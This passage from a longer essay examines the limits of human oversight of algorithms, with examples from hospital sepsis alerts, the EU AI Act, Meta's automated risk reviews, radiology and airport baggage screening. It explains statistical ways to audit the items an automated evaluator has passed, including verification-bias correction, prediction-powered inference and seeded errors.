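An organisation can keep a person in the process without getting much scrutiny from them. In a 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people generally can't perform the oversight these policies require. Requiring it can then legitimise a flawed system, because an agency can answer its critics by pointing to the person who has the final say. That person may also take the blame for errors they had little chance of catching.

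Hospitals' experience with a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, supports the first part of Green's argument. Hundreds of American hospitals used the program, the Epic Sepsis Model, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians could disregard any alert, but they saw alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge how the program performed across a whole population.

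Even a careful reviewer cannot detect some flaws by examining individual cases. Another American program selected patients for additional care by predicting their medical costs. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. A doctor reviewing a single patient's score could not have seen this pattern. In a simulation, predicting illness instead of cost raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

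Neither case proves that human oversight made the systems more acceptable. That would require evidence that hospitals or the public would have rejected the programs without a clinician involved. Green's argument about legitimacy is plausible, but it is harder to test than the claim that reviewers miss errors.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it.

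These rules answer part of Green's criticism, but Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then decide whether to approve the proposal. A system could have the stop button, good instructions and trained overseer that Article 14 envisages and still fail Green's test because the overseer seldom notices when the system should be stopped.

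Knowing AI's weaknesses is not enough to prevent mistakes. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The training didn't eliminate the effect of the errors, but the trial can't show whether it reduced the effect because there was no untrained group.

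Article 14's effects will take longer to observe. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, the article was to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

In May 2025 NPR reported on internal Meta documents that described a plan to automate up to 90% of the company's product risk assessments, in which staff consider whether a new feature could violate privacy, harm children or spread dangerous content. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an immediate decision listing the risks and what the team had to do about them. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still assess new and complex issues.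 But according to NPR, the documents showed that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

The questionnaire may miss risks that a team hasn't thought of. A human assessor might ask about them, though one with hundreds of forms to read might not. In October 2025, news outlets reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organisation as it automated more of the work. If so, Meta used some of the time it saved to reduce staff, although the remaining assessors could still have had more time for each difficult case. These reports don't show whether more harmful features reached users.

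### When a human check adds little

Automation can't reduce human scrutiny much if there was little to begin with. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers stopped hardly any dangerous commands that the classifier would have allowed. Removing a human check like this loses very little, and people can use the time for something they do better.

Alex Moehring, who studied hundreds of radiologists, makes a similar case in Wharton's account. Radiologists with an AI tool performed about as well on average as those without it, even though the tool alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of them. Moehring suggests automating the decisions on which an AI is confident and giving people the harder ones. This could also weaken the contracting paradox, since the harder cases should contain more errors and careful review would find them more often.

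There is some evidence that people do move to harder work. In the Microsoft study, most developers said their reviewing had shifted towards concerns such as design and intent. But these self-reports don't show that the developers found more faults in those areas.

A small experiment on breast screening gives the clearest sign that automated checks can crowd out human scrutiny. Ten readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Sánchez reports that on the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The researchers had included an unusually large number of AI errors, so the experiment doesn't show how many more cancers readers would miss for this reason in ordinary screening.

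A loss of this size can still be smaller than the gain on cancers the AI flags. Suppose an AI flags 85 of 100 cancers and misses 15. At those rates, readers would find about 11 of the 15 without AI and 6 with it, a loss of five. The prompts would make up for this if they helped readers find at least five more of the other 85. The MASAI trial, in which AI-supported screening found more cancers overall, suggests that the gain can exceed the loss.

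The total can also hide a serious loss, because the cancers gained and lost may differ in kind. Similarly, in Park and colleagues' test, ranking answers by review value repaired more errors overall but left every scope distortion unreviewed. An organisation that wants to detect crowding out therefore has to count misses separately for the faults its automated evaluator doesn't cover, and record how much time reviewers spend on hard cases. It should start before introducing the evaluator, so that it has a record of what its reviewers caught without it.

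## Auditing the items that automated checks have passed

As the 10,000-item example showed, reviewers can't measure an automated evaluator's recall from flagged items alone. They see only the faults it flagged, so its recall appears to be 100% even though it missed ten faults.

Medical researchers call it verification bias when a test's result influences whether anyone checks that result. For instance, patients with a suspicious scan usually have a biopsy, but few patients with a normal scan do. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found this bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. Similar gaps in checking occur in financial auditing, hiring and content moderation, according to *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024).

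Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate the bias with 500 imaginary patients:

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

The biopsies found 55 cancers, and the scan had detected 50 of them, an apparent recall of 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy, so the five cancers found among them suggest about 50 in the whole group. By the same reasoning, there are about 67 cancers among the 100 patients with abnormal scans. The corrected recall is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

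This correction assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. If doctors chose the 40 patients for their other worrying symptoms, cancer would be less common among the remaining 360 than among those 40, and the correction would overstate the number of missed cancers. An organisation that learns of missed faults through customer complaints has a similar problem, because the items customers complain about are not typical of the rest.

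The corrected figure can also depend on one or two patients. It would be 77% with two missed cancers among the 40 biopsies and 87% with one. Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in published research. One study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected recall of 100%, which a single missed case would have reduced to 70%. By contrast, a heart disease study found 32 missed cases, and changing that number to 25 or 40 would have moved its recall by only about three points.

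### Training on the evaluator's own selections

Developers often use reviewers' verdicts to train the next version of an evaluator. If they train it only on flagged items, the training data will contain no examples of the faults the current version missed. If they add the unflagged items and label them all as sound, the ten missed faults will serve as examples of good work. In both cases, the new version is likely to miss the same kinds of fault.

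In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that retraining a model only on the cases it accepts can make it as wrong as possible about the cases it rejects. Their proof can be read as describing a lender with two groups of applicants, all of whom would repay. The lender's model rejects everyone in the first group, which makes up nine in ten applicants, so the lender sees repayments only from the second. The model has one adjustable number, and increasing it raises the second group's scores and lowers the first group's. Because every loan the lender can observe is repaid, retraining increases the number as far as it will go, and the model ends up assigning the first group the highest probability of default it can. Retraining on data from all the applicants would have set the number to zero and given both groups the same score.

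Valdrighi and colleagues chose this example to show the worst case. A more flexible model could raise one group's scores without lowering the other's, but it would still have no data to show that its rejections were mistakes. They propose training the model to do well even if the unseen outcomes are as unfavourable as outside knowledge allows. In their lending experiments, models trained this way came close to the performance of models trained on complete data. Reviewers of text or code can usually address the problem more directly by inspecting some of the items the evaluator has passed.

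### What a random sample can show

An audit sample avoids verification bias because chance alone decides which items people check. At five minutes an item, reviewing 300 of the 9,415 unflagged items takes 25 hours. On average, such a sample contains 0.3 faulty items. If reviewers recognise every fault, each one they find stands for about 31 in the unflagged pile, which gives these estimates of recall:

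| Faults in the sample | Chance of this result | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 100% |
| 1 | 24% | 74% |
| 2 or more | 4% | 59% or less |

The true recall is 90%, which one sample of this size can never produce. A clean sample is the likeliest result, and it is weak evidence that the evaluator misses nothing. If a share p of the unflagged items were faulty, a sample of n would contain no faults with probability

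(1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of finding no faults in a sample of 300 items falls to 5% when the fault rate is about 1%. A clean sample therefore rules out only fault rates above roughly 1%, which corresponds to 94 faulty items. If the evaluator had missed 94 faults, its recall would be 49%.

Ruling out even ten missed faults would take a sample of about 2,400 items with no faults in it, and 200 hours of review. An organisation can instead combine small samples over time. If it audited 300 items from a similar batch every week for a year, it would expect to find about 17 faults, and the margin of error on its recall estimate would run from about 85% to 94%. This works only while the evaluator and the items stay much the same, so the count has to start again when a new model is introduced.

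Auditors are less likely to overlook these rare faults if the organisation mixes the audit sample into the ordinary queue without marking it. In the example, about one item in ten would be faulty in a combined queue of 300 audit items and 585 flagged ones.

### Correcting machine scores with a few human ones

Some audits ask about average quality instead of rare faults. A company may want to know how good its chatbot's answers are, for instance. An LLM judge can score every answer, but its average may be too high or too low. People's scores don't have the judge's bias, but an average of only a few is imprecise. *Prediction-Powered Inference*, by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), combines the two:

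estimate = mean machine score on N unreviewed items + mean of (human score − machine score) on n reviewed items

The second term corrects the judge's bias, provided the reviewed items are a random sample. The variance of the estimate, which measures its imprecision, is

variance of (human − machine) / n + variance of machine scores / N

Suppose the judge gives 10,000 unreviewed answers an average of 78 out of 100. People score another 200 answers and average 6 points lower than the judge on them, so the corrected estimate is 72. If the standard deviation is 20 for human scores, 18 for the judge's scores, and 10 for the differences between them, the margin of error is about 1.4 points. The 200 human scores alone would have a margin of 2.8 points, and it would take about 750 human scores to match the precision of the corrected estimate.

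When N is large, the method saves human reviews if the differences between human and machine scores vary less than the human scores themselves. This is true when the correlation between the two is greater than

standard deviation of machine scores / (2 × standard deviation of human scores)

The chatbot example needs a correlation above 0.45, and its figures imply one of 0.87.

The evaluator in the 10,000-item example fails this test. Suppose an organisation uses it to estimate the share of faulty items, counting each flag as 1 and each pass as 0. Because of the 495 false alarms, the difference between the flags and the truth varies nearly five times as much as the truth does. The organisation would therefore need nearly five times as many human reviews as it would without the evaluator.

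*PPI++* (2023) addresses this by adjusting the weight of the machine scores. With the best weight and plenty of machine scores, the share of human reviews saved is about the square of the correlation. The flags in the example have a correlation of 0.36 with the truth, so they would save 13%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies the same rule to comparisons between translation systems, using the correlation between differences in human and machine scores. Even a metric that tends to disagree with people can save work, because consistent disagreement is still informative.

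The saving isn't guaranteed with small samples, because the organisation has to estimate the best weight from the same few human scores. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed scores, the correlation has to exceed 1/√(n − 2) to produce a saving. That threshold is 0.24 for 20 reviews and 0.07 for 200. They also found that using the same reviews to set the weight and calculate the margin of error can make the margin too narrow.

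These methods help less with estimating how many faulty items the evaluator has passed. Every passed item has the same flag value, zero, so the flags don't distinguish the faulty ones from the rest. The evaluator's underlying scores may help a little. A second evaluator could be more useful, but only if it doesn't share the first one's errors.

### Where to use more human reviews

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses the same idea to plan a study in two stages. First an LLM judge rates all N items. People then rate a random subset, and each item's chance of selection is fixed in advance. Suppose the study would need n* human ratings without the judge, and R² is the square of the correlation between the judge's ratings and people's. Rearranging Kim's variance formula gives the number of human ratings needed:

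n = N × (1 − R²) / (N / n* − R²)

With n* = 200 and R² = 0.7, a study needs 65 human ratings if it has 2,000 LLM ratings, and about 92 if it has only 400. Adding more LLM ratings brings diminishing returns and can't reduce the number of human ratings needed below 60.

The judge may predict people well on some kinds of item and poorly on others. Kim considers 500 items with an R² of 0.8 and 500 with an R² of 0.3. The plan with the fewest reviews has people rate 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second, or 94 in total. Rating the same share of each would take about 101 reviews for the same precision. The saving is modest, never exceeding 13% in Kim's comparisons. A badly chosen split can require many more reviews. Giving 150 to the predictable items and 45 to the others, or 195 in total, would be no more precise than the 94.

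R² has to be estimated from a pilot study, and if the estimate is too high, the main study will have too few human ratings. The risk is greater for anyone who skips the correction. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which has similar planning formulas, warns that treating machine predictions as human labels leads to samples that are too small.

In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) set each item's chance of review in proportion to the size of the machine's expected error. To keep the average unbiased, they divide each correction by the item's chance of review. Suppose a machine scores an answer 80, a person would score it 70, and the chance of review is one in ten. Nine times out of ten, nobody reviews the answer and it counts as 80. When a person does review it, it counts as 80 − 10/0.1, or −20. The expected score is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × (−20) = 70,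 which matches the person's score.

In one of Zrnic and Candès's experiments, the method needed over 80% fewer human labels than a random sample without machine predictions. It works badly when the machine is confidently wrong. If the answer above had a one-in-a-thousand chance of review and someone did review it, its correction would be −10,000, which could distort the whole estimate. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix in some uniform sampling, which gives every item a reasonable chance of review.

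In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) estimated a presidential candidate's approval rate from survey data, using a model they had trained on few examples. Choosing people by the model's uncertainty gave worse estimates than choosing them at random. Their remedy is to estimate how reliable the uncertainty scores are and sample more uniformly when the scores are less reliable. With enough data and a good estimate of the model's errors, this should do no worse than uniform sampling.

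### Seeded errors in airport screening

All these methods assume that human verdicts are correct. An organisation can test that assumption by planting errors among the real items. Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was artificial. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the added image.

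The system records each screener's hit rate, the share of artificial threats they report. European rules require extra training for screeners whose rate is too low. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million artificial threats shown to 728 screeners at one airport over four years in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. With about 100 artificial threats per screener, hit rates had a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in them reflected real differences between screeners. The airport added threats to 2.9% of bags, so a screener would need to check about 3,400 bags to see 100 threats.

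Buser and colleagues note that decisions about individuals call for a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. By the formula they used, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 artificial threats, and reaching 0.9 would take about 390. The threats also have to be hard enough to distinguish between screeners, because those who catch nearly everything all have similar scores.

Hit rates on artificial threats also predicted the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. This is good evidence that these hit rates measure a relevant skill. Earlier evidence was mixed, with a correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in another.

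Airports also hope that making threats less rare will keep screeners attentive, and regular feedback may improve motivation, but the evidence for these effects is less direct. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes a four-month field study in which hit rates fell during sessions of up to an hour only when screeners had many images to check per minute. But the hit rates came from the artificial threats, so the study can't show how attentive the screeners would have been without them. More frequent threats may also make people more willing to report one, which would increase false alarms as well as detections.

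Artificial threats can be easier to spot than real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 X-ray images containing artificial threats. The screeners considered 34% of the images unrealistic, for example because a gun seemed to pass through a shoe or lay where no attacker would leave it. They considered 65% unrealistic when the threat was added to loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was added to a bag.

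The average hit rate at that airport was 88%. If screeners caught every unrealistic threat, they caught only about 82% of the realistic ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that hit rates probably overstate how many real threats screeners detect but remain useful for comparing screeners.

Seeded errors can also improve an audit's count of faults. Suppose auditors catch 70% of the seeded errors among passed items. They would probably find only 12 of the 17 real faults in the year of samples described above, and dividing 12 by 0.7 corrects the count. If the seeded errors are easier to spot than the real ones, the corrected count will still be too low. Seeded errors also don't measure how well auditors catch kinds of fault that nobody thought to seed. The organisation also has to remove every seeded error before the items go into use, including those the auditors miss.

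### Catching faults now or learning what gets missed

Auditing passed items leaves reviewers less time for flagged items, where they find far more faults. Suppose a team has 49 hours per batch, just enough to review all 585 flags. A 300-item audit takes 25 of those hours, so the team has to skip 300 flags. In the earlier example of a stricter threshold, the 416 lowest-scoring flags contained 20 faults. Skipping 300 of these would let through up to 14 faults, while the audit would find 0.3 faults on average.

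The audit is worthwhile only if the team uses what it learns. A team that ran ten such audits would let through up to 140 faults and find about three. If those three revealed a kind of fault that made up half of the evaluator's misses, and engineers changed the evaluator to catch it, the evaluator would catch five more faults in every later batch. Those extra catches would make up for the 140 faults after 28 batches, or sooner if they were more serious than the faults the team let through. A team that never changes its evaluator, thresholds or review rules in response to an audit would do better to read the flags instead.

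Sampling by stakes makes the choice less stark, because some passed items are worth reading anyway. Suppose 415 of the 9,415 unflagged items affect payments, and these include five of the ten missed faults. The team could divide its 300 audit reviews in either of these ways:

| | Same rate for all items | More payment items |
|---|---|---|
| Payment items reviewed | 13 | 200 |
| Other items reviewed | 287 | 100 |
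| Payment faults found, on average | 0.16 | 2.4 |
| Chance of finding at least one payment fault | 15% | 96% |

With the second plan, the team catches serious faults now and gets a useful estimate of how many payment faults the evaluator misses. To estimate misses across the whole batch, the team has to count each fault among the payment items about twice and each fault among the others 90 times. But the team learns less about the other 9,000 items. If the 100 it reviews from that group are all sound, up to 3% of the group, or about 270 items, could still be faulty.

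Sampling by type of item works the same way. A team might review more of the letters about legal claims, or more code from a newly installed agent, because it has less evidence about how well the evaluator handles them. Once it has enough evidence, it can move the reviews elsewhere. It should still sample every group at a known rate, because its guess about where the evaluator is weak may be wrong.
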